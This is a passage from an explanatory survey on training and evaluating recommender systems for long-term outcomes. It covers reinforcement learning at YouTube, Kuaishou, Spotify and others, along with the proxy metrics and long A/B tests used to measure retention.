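*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) presents SlateQ, another Google method for recommending several items at once. It assumes that the user picks at most one item from a page, or slate, and that what happens afterward depends only on that item. The value of a page then splits into parts:

**value of the page = sum of (chance of picking the item × long-term value of the item)**

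The system can therefore learn a value for each item instead of for every possible page. The discount factor reflects the expected length of a session, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019). In a live test on YouTube's homepage, SlateQ increased engagement compared with recommendations that ignored later rewards. The tested version estimates long-term values under the existing policy and then improves that policy once. It too would therefore undervalue an item whose benefits appear only if the follow-up recommendations change.

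The Learned Ranking Function, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024, optimizes YouTube's ranking stage over a longer horizon. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The function's main reward is based on users' predicted satisfaction with what they watch, similar to the survey-based reward that Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues had developed.

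Someone who clicks on nothing in a list of suggestions may still go to the homepage and watch something else. The system therefore estimates a video's lift, which is the cumulative reward expected after a click on it minus the cumulative reward expected if the user leaves the list. It also assumes that people look through the list from the top and at each video either click, leave or go on to the next one. Under these assumptions, the best order sorts videos by

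**score = chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift**

Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user leave, and a lift of 5 minutes. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the user leave, and a lift of 4 minutes. A scores 10/(10 + 10) × 5 = 2.5, and B scores 5/(5 + 1) × 4 = 3.3, so B goes first even though fewer people click on it. If A went first, more people would leave before they saw B.

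YouTube first launched a simpler version, which multiplied the ordinary predicted click rate by lift. This version raised the main measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%) over the earlier hand-built formula. Accounting for people who leave the list added 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%).

Another experiment assigned zero value to leaving the list, so a click got credit even for viewing that would have happened anyway. The satisfaction credited to suggestions on the watch page rose by 0.2%, which would have looked like an improvement to a team responsible only for that page, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

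This experiment is good evidence for accounting for what users would otherwise do, but the tests do not isolate the effect of the longer horizon. The earlier formula differed from the new system in other ways, and the experiments lasted about a week. Lift can also mislead, because people who click may have been in the mood to watch more whatever the list contained. The model predicts lift from information about users and their context, which may not capture mood.

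Wu and colleagues avoided off-policy correction by training on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, that the system itself ranks. The model has only about 10,000 parameters, so this share can supply enough data. It trains on activity from the past few days, which is longer than the period used in the 2019 system but too short to show a gradual loss of interest over months.

### Correcting for more of the session

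*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the terms that YouTube's method left out. The researchers, at AI VK in Moscow, used a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. A session is a run of recommended tracks, and the reward for each track is 1 if the user likes it, plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track played. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward ten tracks later counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

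Their model processes a whole listening history in one pass, so it can calculate the probability of every track in a session under both the old and new policies. Each update multiplies up to ten ratios of these probabilities, one for the current choice and one for each of the nine that follow. In the piano example, logged sessions in which the second lesson came up would count for more if the new policy is more likely to recommend it. The method still leaves out the ratios for earlier choices, which would correct for how often the new policy reaches each point in a session.

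Matveev and colleagues had no live platform, so they estimated each policy's reward by combining reweighted logs with a model trained to predict how users would react. For comparison, the listeners' actual sessions had an average cumulative reward of 0.586.

| Training method | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| Predict the next recommended track | 0.605 |
| Predict tracks that users liked or played in full | 0.618 |
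| Reinforcement learning, no correction | 0.613 |
| Reinforcement learning, one ratio | 0.625 |
| Reinforcement learning, up to ten ratios | 0.631 |
| Reinforcement learning, up to fifteen ratios | 0.630 |

Using ten ratios instead of one improves the estimate by about 0.9%, and the best result is 2% better than ordinary training on liked or fully played tracks. Without any correction, reinforcement learning does worse than that simpler training. The size of the gain over ordinary training depends on how it is estimated, and it is only 0.2% when estimated from the simulated reactions alone.

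The researchers also got the best results by capping the combined weight at 0.5, so a run of choices that the new policy is twice as likely to make as the old one counts no more than a run it is half as likely to make. The correction mostly reduces the influence of choices the new policy would avoid, and does little to emphasize those it prefers. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates cannot replace an A/B test.

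### How widely platforms use these methods

YouTube uses reinforcement learning over sessions at very large scale, but it is not the industry's standard way of ranking. In 2024 Wu and colleagues still listed Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou among the platforms that relied on hand-built formulas. In March 2026 Rawat found few well-documented deployments of reinforcement learning in any industry outside games, robotics and language models. Nearly all were at a handful of very large companies, and most controlled a narrow part of an existing system. Gains in live tests typically ranged from a fraction of a percent to a few percent.

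Some of these systems make decisions other than which video to show. Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send some notifications, with a penalty for each one sent, and it reported more activity and meaningful interactions than under the earlier system. The Chinese shopping platform Taobao used reinforcement learning to help rank newly listed products by the value they were likely to earn over their early lifetime. In a one-week test, sales of those products were 18% higher than when they were ranked by predicted clicks. However, this value covers a product's results over several days and does not measure how shoppers fare.

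Pinterest has reported unusually large gains for video. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on simulated sessions in which the existing prediction model generated users' reactions. In an A/B test on 40 million users, the number of videos watched rose by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Saves, which the policy was trained to increase, rose by 3.69%.

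This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the horizon than YouTube's 2019 tests did, because one policy ranked videos by the predicted chance of an immediate save and the other by expected saves over the session. But ranking by one prediction is a weaker baseline than the weighted formulas platforms usually use, which helps explain the large gains. The horizon was also short. With a discount factor of 0.75, a save ten videos later counted about 6% as much as an immediate one.

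A platform can also use reinforcement learning without lengthening the horizon. Kuaishou's OneRec is a single large model that generates recommendations and is trained partly by reinforcement learning. Matveev and colleagues argue that this training fits the model to an existing ranking model's scores rather than optimizing long-term reward. The choice of reward still matters. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), rewarding predicted viewing time can greatly increase how long people watch while sharply reducing the number of videos they view.

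## Measuring retention with long experiments and proxy metrics

YouTube's reinforcement learning systems count rewards over hours or a few days, but a subscriber can take months to decide to leave. Retention is measured long after the recommendations that may have influenced it, and a single ranking change usually affects it very little. People also leave for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, such as a lack of money or an expired credit card.

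Platforms therefore judge most changes by short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that these typically last three days to three months. The paper grew out of a workshop with 26 people from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that companies care most about outcomes that such experiments are too short to measure.

### Short tests that pointed the wrong way

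A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives had set goals for the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

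Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

**queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session**

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its standard for judging experiments, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often. In a hypothetical example, users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. With worse results, they have 9 sessions with 2.5 queries each, so total queries rise by 12.5% to 22.5 while sessions fall by 10%.

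Sigerson and colleagues describe a later experiment that supports Bing's assumption. Bing deliberately worsened its search results for some users. These users at first put more effort into the same tasks, then gradually came back less often.

Google's search ads team found that people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, which the team calls ads blindness, while people who see good ones become more willing to click. A short test of showing more ads measures the extra clicks but misses most of this learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two experiment designs that isolate the learning effect.

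In the first comparison, one group gets the changed ads for about three months while another keeps the old ones, and then both groups get the same ads. Any remaining difference in how readily they click must come from what they saw before. This comparison produces a result only after the three months are over, so Google added a second one. Each day it draws a fresh group from users who normally see the old ads and shows them the changed ones. The fresh group and the long-running group see the same ads that day, but only the long-running group has had weeks to learn from them, so the difference in how readily they click shows how much those users have learned so far.

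In ten such studies, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then leveled off. Google assigned browser cookies rather than people to the groups, so colleagues asked whether the effects might be an artifact of cookies that last for months. Hohnhold and coauthors think this unlikely, because the quality of the ads predicted how users' behavior would change. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reports that both users and the business benefited. These studies measured clicks on ads, not return visits, but they showed that a company could measure a slow change in habits before it was complete.

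Facebook needed a year to see the benefit of sending fewer notifications. It sent some users only the most relevant ones, and at first they spent less time on Facebook. The company's analysts kept the test going because they suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes usage "inching back up" until, after a year, this group was using Facebook more than users who got the normal number of notifications. The analysts attribute this to people opening the app more often on their own when they were interrupted less.

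Facebook also tested showing a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and against sites built mainly to carry ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. This resembles YouTube's experience with tabloid videos, except that Facebook's reversal took much longer to appear.

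### How often short tests mislead

These cases are well known partly because they are surprising. Most of the experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare and overrepresented in published accounts. They expected reversals mainly when a company changes how it treats content quality, raises prices, or pushes game players too hard to spend money.

Netflix ran the largest published check, comparing predictions from the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests with outcomes after 63 days. The tests covered 1,098 versions of the product. *PROXIMA* (2026) summarizes the result as 95% consistency, with 79% precision for decisions to launch.

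The two figures are compatible because most changes have no detectable effect, so the early and later data agree on most of them. Suppose the early data favor launching 100 out of 1,000 versions. At 79% precision, the later data confirm 79 of these but not the other 21. If the later data also favor 29 versions that the early data missed, the two disagree on 50 versions and agree on the other 95%. Some of the 21 may have been good changes, since the 63-day results are noisy too.

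A short test can show the right direction of an effect but give a badly wrong estimate of its size. Participants in the workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its eventual level. If it builds up along a smooth exponential curve, a two-week test captures only about 28% of the eventual effect. When YouTube made homepage recommendations more varied, the number of people watching at least one video a day rose, and the gain kept growing during a test of more than four months. Effects can also fade. When Pinterest added badges to its app, daily users jumped by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

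### Why Netflix cannot simply measure retention

Retention is closest to a direct business goal at a subscription service. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that Netflix's revenue then came entirely from monthly fees and that members could easily cancel. They therefore considered maximizing revenue through product changes roughly the same as maximizing the value members got from the service.

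But retention was already so high that only a very meaningful improvement could raise it by even 0.1 percentage points. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that if about half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs roughly 2 million members in each group to detect a difference of that size. The reason is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two groups would vary by chance:

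**standard error = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points**

A difference of 0.1 points is two standard errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. The required number of members grows with the square of the precision, so to detect a difference of 0.01 points, Netflix would need 200 million members per group, and it had about 65 million in total. If 95% of members stayed, only about 380,000 per group would be needed to detect the 0.1-point difference, but the smallest effects would still be undetectable.

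Running an experiment for longer does not always make its results more precise. At Bing, Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error on several key metrics did not shrink as an experiment continued and included more users.

Netflix ran its tests for two to six months, preferably on new members, because existing members often react to the change itself, for example when a familiar button moves. But new members had a free month, so few canceled before it ended. A low single-digit percentage of members canceled each month, and many of those cancellations came from failed payments rather than a decision to leave.

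Sometimes a test showed a statistically significant gain in retention with no increase in viewing, but the gain usually disappeared when Netflix repeated these tests. The company therefore also looked at viewing hours, which were strongly correlated with retention and easier to change. But someone who discovers a series with 60 hour-long episodes may watch for weeks, while someone who discovers a film finishes it in an evening. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that measuring hours gave far too much weight to long series, and that counting the different titles watched probably gave too much to films.

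### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix trains its recommender on proxy rewards. These can, for example, give more credit for a series that a member finishes within days than for one the member abandons after one episode, even though the member clicked on both. Pan and colleagues call improving these rewards "reward engineering". An engineer hypothesizes that a certain behavior reflects lasting satisfaction, builds that behavior into the reward, trains a new policy and runs an A/B test.

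Many useful signals arrive late. A Netflix member may watch a few minutes of a show on the first day and take several weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited for these signals, its recommender would fall out of date and do especially badly with new releases. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far.

In an invented example, starting a show earns 1 point and finishing it another 4. After the first evening, a model estimates a 60% chance that the member will finish. The provisional reward is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 points, and it moves toward 5 if later evidence makes finishing more likely, or toward 1 if less likely. Pan and colleagues find it simpler to reason about whether someone finished a show, and leave the forecasting to a separate model, than to define the reward directly in terms of the first evening's viewing.

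Netflix often finds that a model with better scores on logged data has no effect in an A/B test, or even lowers measures of long-term satisfaction. Pan and colleagues usually attribute this to a reward that differs from what keeps members satisfied, because a more accurate model also fits that difference more accurately. They then adjust the reward and test again.

### Learning from past experiments

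Netflix can also check a proxy against past A/B tests. Analysts identify the changes they would have launched based on the proxy, then add up how those changes affected the north star, the long-term measure the company ultimately wants to improve. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes such a check on 123 tests of recommendation algorithms and similar features. A new proxy did better than the existing one, and Netflix had since calculated it for 257 tests.

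The archive can also help set a proxy's weights. Each old test provides estimates of its effects on the proxy and on retention. An analyst can fit a line to these pairs of estimates, and the slope suggests how much retention changes when the proxy rises by one unit. This is better than comparing heavy viewers with light viewers, who also differ in other ways, such as how much free time they have. In a 21-month experiment with ads on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such comparisons were often biased and sometimes gave the effect the wrong sign.

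But the simple slope is also misleading, because both estimates come from the same people. If the group with the new ranking happens to include more people with free evenings, it will watch more this week and cancel less next month even if the ranking has no effect. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by randomly reshuffling users between the groups in old experiments, so that no real effects remain. Any two metrics that are correlated among users will still appear strongly related across these fake experiments.

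Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, correct for this by subtracting the noise. They estimate it from how much the two metrics vary, and vary together, among ordinary users, and then scale it by the size of the experiments. With a single proxy, the corrected slope is

**slope = (observed covariance − noise covariance) / (observed variance − noise variance)**

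Covariance measures how much two quantities move together, in this case the effects on the proxy and on retention. The variances are for the proxy alone.

Suppose the measured effects on the proxy and on retention in past tests have a covariance of 5, and the effects on the proxy have a variance of 10. The simple slope is 5 / 10 = 0.5. If noise accounts for 4 of the covariance and 6 of the variance, the corrected slope is (5 − 4) / (10 − 6) = 0.25. An analyst who used the simple slope would predict twice the gain in retention that the corrected slope predicts.

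Adding more experiments of the same size would not fix the problem, because each would be just as noisy. Doubling the number of users in each experiment would halve the noise to 2 and 3. The simple slope would then be (1 + 2) / (4 + 3), or about 0.43, which is closer to 0.25 but still far too high.

Noise can even reverse the apparent relationship between a proxy and the long-term outcome. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more may also buy more, but a change that makes items more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. If the true covariance in the worked example were −1 instead of 1, the observed covariance would be 3. The simple slope would be 0.3 instead of the true −0.25, and a company using it would promote clickbait.

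The bias is large in practice. Bibaut and colleagues recalculated 96 comparisons from Netflix's tests with smaller samples of users. The slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. Their correction removed a median of about 63% of the bias in the covariance. They had no independent record of the true effects, so they measured bias against corrected estimates from the full experiments. The test shows that the method gives more consistent answers at different sample sizes, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with known effects.

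Subtracting the noise covariance also becomes unreliable when noise makes up most of what analysts observe. In the worked example, if the noise covariance were 4.5 instead of 4, the slope would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines a platform whose north-star metric was profit during an experiment and the four weeks after it. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit reflected real effects, compared with 76% for the median proxy. The profit measurements were far noisier than the data on which Bibaut and colleagues validated their correction.

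Analysts can avoid the subtraction by splitting each experiment's users in half at random. They measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on retention in the other, so the two estimates no longer share the same random error. Each estimate is less precise, however, because it relies on fewer users.

### Behavior that predicts more frequent visits

Google researchers looked for proxies in users' behavior over several weeks. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed 2 million people who rarely visited a platform with billions of users. After five months, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors. In a longer study, people who became frequent visitors took a median of 14 weeks to do so. Some changed within a month, while others alternated between visiting rarely and often for much longer.

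As people visited more often, they watched a wider range of topics but also concentrated more on a few favorites. The share of items they watched for a long time or nearly to the end rose from under 20% to 46%. The share of topics they came back to repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9%. The researchers counted a topic in this second group once someone had watched more than a set number of items on it, so some of that rise comes simply from people watching more.

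Wang and colleagues then tested whether behavior in the first four weeks could predict who would become a frequent visitor. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, their model identified the frequent visitor 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had watched similar amounts at the start, this fell to between 57% and 63%. The most consistent predictors were the variety of topics and the time between visits to the homepage.

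Prediction alone does not make a good reward. Meta's survey question about returning for similar posts was much better at forecasting who would return than at improving the ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore put their two predictors into the rewards of a live recommender, which they trained with the same method that Chen and colleagues had used at YouTube. For variety, the new reward was

**new reward = old reward × e^(5 × change in entropy)**

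Entropy measures variety, and it rises when viewing covers more topics or is spread more evenly among them. The system calculates it over two weeks of viewing, with and without the latest item. Suppose someone has watched eight music videos and two cooking videos. Another music video lowers the entropy slightly, so its reward is multiplied by 0.88. A third cooking video gets a multiplier of 1.53, and a first video about gardening gets 3.7. The multiplier applies to the old reward, which is zero if the user doesn't watch the video.

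In an A/B test, this reward increased both the platform's main measure of enjoyment and its measure of long-term visiting. The gains grew during the test, which may have been because people's expectations of the platform gradually changed. A second reward gave an item 11 times its usual credit if the user watched it and then returned to the homepage within a set time for another substantial viewing. This also made people visit more often, mostly those who had visited rarely.

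These results are stronger evidence than the predictions, because the researchers randomized changes to the recommender and observed what users did. But the researchers measured long-term visiting by a proxy, so the tests did not establish how many of these users had become frequent visitors five months later.

### Combining a proxy with the goal

A proxy that responds quickly to changes tends to be a worse guide to the long-term goal. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports this trade-off from data and proposes choosing proxies that do well on both counts. Netflix has since worked on a related problem. Many of its experiments measure both the proxy and the long-term goal, and analysts need to know which measurement to rely on when the two disagree.

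Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines them in a weighted average:

**blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the north star**

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and Chou chooses it to maximize the total gain in the north star from the changes Netflix would launch. In a small experiment, the measured change in the north star is mostly noise, so the proxy gets most of the weight. The north star gets more weight as the number of users grows.

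Retention is one of Chou's motivating examples, but the method's first reported use at Netflix combines clicks with plays. The data came from 15 A/B tests of 50 versions. About 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays, which matter more to the company. With fewer than 2 million users per group, the best rule relied entirely on clicks. The weight on clicks fell to 52% at 5 million users, the typical size, and to about 10% at 25 million. Chou estimates that the blended rule would have produced more plays than using either metric alone at every group size in the data.

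In simulations, Chou also found that using only the proxy was risky. When a change had no true effect on the north star, larger experiments were more likely to lead to a recommendation to launch it, because they were better at detecting a real effect on the proxy and the rule counted that effect as a success. When the blend included the north star, this risk fell as experiments grew.

Combining metrics cannot detect an effect that has not happened yet. For example, if a change will cause people to cancel in six months, no weighting of the clicks and cancellations in a four-week test will reveal it.

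### The rewards in GenRec

Netflix's newest published ranker also depends on proxies. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender based on a large language model that is first trained on data about Netflix's catalog and members. The system writes out a member's viewing history as text, and the model scores the whole catalog in one pass.

If the model learned only to predict what members watch next, it might recommend too many titles to binge-watch and too few that are new to them. Netflix therefore uses separate reward models to score each past viewing. Viewing scores higher if it encourages members to come back, explore more of the catalog or stay engaged over time. Other rewards serve business aims, such as a balance between films, games and live events. The system turns these scores into a weight for each training example, much as YouTube weighted clicks by the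 seconds watched.

This is still ordinary training on past choices, so it needs no simulated sessions or corrections for long chains of recommendations. Reinforcement learning gave better results in early trials, but Netflix judged it too expensive for regular use.

Netflix tested GenRec for four weeks on about 10% of its traffic. Li and colleagues report a statistically significant gain of 0.006% in their core online metric compared with the existing ranker. The two systems differed in almost every respect, including the model, its inputs and the amount of training data, so the test cannot show how much the rewards contributed to the gain. The test was also shorter than the two to six months that Netflix considered normal in 2015.

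### When a system optimizes the proxy

A proxy can pass every check against past experiments and still fail once a company starts to optimize for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds, in its old tests, that changes which raise activity on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team then raises day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Day-60 activity may not rise with it, because the changes in the old tests made the product more useful and a reminder does not.

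A recommender trained on a proxy can do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose Netflix's past tests got members to finish more series by matching them with shows they liked, and every four extra completions per 1,000 members kept one more subscriber, a slope of 0.25. A system trained to maximize completions might start recommending short series to everyone, because people are more likely to finish six episodes than sixty. If completions rise by 40 per 1,000 members, the slope predicts 10 more subscribers. But if only 8 of the 40 come from better matches and the rest have no effect on retention, the true gain is 2. It could be negative if people who prefer long series begin to cancel.

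The correction for noise would not detect this. It gives a better estimate of how the proxy and retention moved together in past tests, but the new system has changed why the proxy moves. Bibaut and colleagues state that their slope applies to a new change only if the change affects the long-term outcome through the proxy, or if its other effects are unrelated to its effect on the proxy. A system that searches for any way to raise the proxy is likely to violate that condition.

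Sigerson and colleagues therefore advise against applying a proxy learned from one kind of experiment, such as changes to notifications, to another kind, such as changes to ranking. Even within one kind, old experiments become less informative as the product changes. Past experiments are also a biased sample. Teams usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially if they are harmful, so companies have little long-run evidence about the changes that would do the most damage.

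The participants mainly recommended running at least a few long experiments, because nothing else can confirm that a proxy still works. These experiments are expensive to maintain and deprive some users of improvements for months. They can also be hard to interpret, because engineers often keep updating the version under test, and the algorithms keep learning from new data. After a year, an experiment may be measuring the combined effect of dozens of changes, most of them made after it began.

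## Training recommenders on return visits

Netflix trains on proxies because retention is too slow and noisy to optimize alone. Spotify, Kuaishou and a few other platforms include return visits in the objective itself, so they have to decide which recommendations get credit when someone comes back. Spotify credits a podcast recommendation with later listening to the same podcast. Kuaishou measures how soon people reopen the app and credits the whole previous session.

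### Spotify's bet on listening habits

Spotify would learn little by recommending podcasts at random and seeing whose total listening rises over the next two months. Maystre and colleagues showed this using data from a past test of two ways to choose one podcast to recommend. One way led to far more listening to the chosen show, but even with 2.56 million recommendations, there was no clear difference in people's total podcast listening over 60 days. The standard error was over 350 times that of Spotify's own method, so matching that method's precision would take more than 120,000 (about 350²) times as much data.

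Spotify gets its precision from an assumption. Maystre and colleagues suppose that a recommendation matters in the long run mainly by starting a habit with one item, such as a podcast that someone plays whenever a new episode comes out. The system can then ignore the rest of the person's listening. For shows the user has never played, the score is

**score = chance of a first listen × (1 + stickiness)**

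Stickiness is the predicted number of days, out of the 59 after the first listen, on which the user will play the show again. The score adds 1 to stickiness to count the day of the first listen. In an invented example, show A has a 10% chance of a first listen and a stickiness of 2 days, so it scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. Show B has a 6% chance and a stickiness of 8 days, so it scores 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 and ranks higher.

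Spotify takes the chance of a first listen from a model it already had. To estimate stickiness, it takes everyone who first played a show at least 60 days ago and counts the days each person came back to it. It then fits a linear model that predicts this count from a list of numbers describing each person's tastes. Spotify treats people who found the show through search the same as those who found it through a recommendation, so the model has far more data than any one part of the app could supply.

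The full formula also subtracts the chance that the user would have played the show anyway. This chance is tiny for unfamiliar shows: users were roughly a tenth as likely to discover a show Spotify had chosen for them if it was not displayed. The subtraction matters much more for shows people already know. A regular listener will probably play today's episode with or without a reminder, so the reminder deserves little credit. In past data, recommendations of familiar shows often seemed to have the most effect on people who had been listening less, but Maystre and colleagues had not confirmed this in an A/B test.

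### Two podcast tests

Spotify first tried the score on a home-screen banner that recommended one show to each user. Editors in 12 markets picked between 3 and 74 of Spotify's own or exclusive shows as candidates. The control system chose the show with the highest chance of a first listen. All the versions in the test picked the same show for about 37% of users, so the results cover the other 63%.

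Over the next 60 days, users who got the new system spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show than the control group did, and played it on 32% more days, although fewer of them tried it. The predicted stickiness almost exactly matched the actual stickiness. This supports the decision to learn from people who had found shows in other ways, which could have made the predictions too high because those people might have been keener listeners than people who tapped on a banner.

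The 81% figure covers only the recommended show, and time spent on it may have replaced time spent on other podcasts. A nine-week test on a shelf of suggestions, with tens of thousands of eligible shows, better shows the overall effect. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the control group. The number of users who made a lasting discovery, defined as at least three days and two hours of listening within six weeks, rose by 5.4%. The benefits took many weeks to appear in full. None of these measures includes time spent on music, which the extra podcast listening may have replaced.

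### Forecasting 60 days from the first few

A new show has no listeners who discovered it 60 days ago, so Spotify's system gave every new show the same default stickiness and could not recognize an unusually good one for two months. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this delay by forecasting the 60-day result from the data available so far. A bandit is a machine-learning system that learns by choosing among options with unknown rewards.

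The system uses records of older shows to estimate how many listeners typically come back on each of the 60 days, and how closely returns on one day are related to returns on another. If shows that do well in the first week usually do well in the eighth, early data are very useful for forecasting. A new show starts with the typical forecast. Each day, the system adds another day of activity from everyone who has discovered the show and revises its estimates for all 60 days, including those no listener has reached yet.

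A simplified example with invented numbers uses only the first week. Suppose listeners to past shows came back on an average of 0.5 days in the first week and 2 days in all. These averages varied between shows, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.2, and had a correlation of 0.8. The first 100 listeners to a new show come back on an average of 0.8 days in their first week. If individual listeners vary with a standard deviation of 1 day, the average of 100 listeners has an error variance of 1² / 100 = 0.01. The revised forecast is

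**2 + (0.8 × 0.2 × 1.2) / (0.2² + 0.01) × (0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 3.2 days**

With 10 listeners, the error variance would be 0.1, and the forecast would rise only to 2.4 days. The system thus adjusts its forecast only slightly when it has few listeners, and more as others arrive. Spotify's version does this separately for each day's activity and accounts for each listener's tastes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on real listening records for 200 shows. Choosing shows by whether listeners came back the next day, a typical short-term proxy, worked badly throughout. Waiting for complete 60-day results worked about as badly until the first results arrived. The system with daily forecasts did almost as well as a hypothetical one given all 60 days of results immediately. But when they replaced what it had learned from older shows with an uninformative starting point, it did no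 better than waiting. The method therefore depends on new shows behaving much like past ones.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The control group already had the stickiness model, so the test measured only the benefit of faster forecasts. The figures below are per impression on the shelf.

| Change compared with control | All shows | Recent releases |
|---|---|---|
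| First listens | Slightly lower | Nearly 30% higher |
| Days of listening over 60 days | 7% higher | Over 50% higher |
| Minutes over 60 days | Over 10% higher | Over 50% higher |
| Days of listening after the first | Over 10% higher | Over 50% higher |

Recent releases appeared only about 2% more often than in the control group, so most of the improvement came from choosing better releases and showing them to the right people. The new system gave fewer impressions to the half of recent shows that later proved less sticky.

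These measures count only listening that began with a tap on the recommendation, so they don't show whether people listened to more podcasts in total. The live version also left out the part of the published algorithm that tries shows with uncertain forecasts in order to learn about them, and always ranked shows by their current forecast. The test supports the forecasting method, which Spotify has since introduced for all users, but it didn't measure the value of deliberate exploration.

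### Kuaishou and the time between sessions

Short videos rarely have a second episode, so Kuaishou uses a broader signal, which is how soon people reopen the app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained to shorten that time. During a session, the app repeatedly requests videos and receives six each time.

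At each request, the policy sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app then ranks videos by the usual weighted sum of these predictions. Kuaishou has in effect replaced a fixed formula with one that changes with the user and the moment.

The policy tries to minimize the gaps between sessions:

**total = T₁ + 0.95 T₂ + 0.95² T₃ + …**

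T₁ is the time from the last request of this session to the first request of the next one, T₂ is the gap between that next session and the one after it, and so on. If someone stays away for 8 hours and then for 12, the first two terms add up to 8 + 0.95 × 12 = 19.4 hours.

The system observes a gap only when the person comes back, but it must evaluate the weights it set at many points in the session. Cai and colleagues therefore train a second model, called a critic, to predict the total from the user's state and the chosen weights. For the last request of a session, the critic is trained to match the observed gap plus 0.95 times its own prediction for the next session. For each earlier request, it is trained to match its prediction for the following request. This passes information about the gap back through the session, and the policy shifts its weights in whatever direction the critic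 predicts will shorten future gaps.

The discount applies only between sessions. If the system applied it at every request, a gap that came 50 requests later would count for only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its full value, and the start of a long session would get very little credit. Without a discount inside the session, every request is credited with the same gap, so the critic can learn which requests mattered only by comparing many sessions in which similar users got different weights.

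The raw gap between visits mostly reflects what kind of user someone is. Cai and colleagues therefore divide it by a rough prediction, which is a threshold multiplied by the chance that the gap will be longer than the threshold. If the threshold were 20 hours, a frequent visitor with a 10% chance of staying away longer would have a predicted gap of 2 hours, and coming back after 3 hours would give a ratio of 1.5. An occasional visitor with an 80% chance would have a predicted gap of 16 hours, and coming back after 12 would give a ratio of 0.75. The system would treat the 12-hour gap as the better result because its ratio is lower. It also trains separate policies for more and less active users, so that the most active do not dominate.

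Return visits are only part of what the policy optimizes. A second critic, which has equal weight in training, predicts watch time and interactions, plus a bonus for unfamiliar situations. Cai and colleagues added it because the gaps between visits are observed too rarely to train the policy efficiently on their own.

In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, users returned after 2.00 days on average when a basic version of the recommender considered only the next gap between visits, and after 1.96 days when it also counted later gaps. Unlike most tests of recommenders, this one changed only how far ahead the system looked, but its users were simulated.

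In the live test, Kuaishou compared the full system with an automated search for good ranking weights. The full system's gains grew slowly for 80 days, then rose sharply until about day 100. Cai and colleagues do not explain why. By then, people were opening the app 0.45% more often than under the automated search, and daily active users were up 0.2%. Next-day retention was up 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. Since openings rose by more than twice as much as daily users, over half of the extra openings probably came on days when people were using the app anyway. Cai and colleagues do not say which outcome the automated search was maximizing, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from rewarding return visits.

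### Retention as a flow

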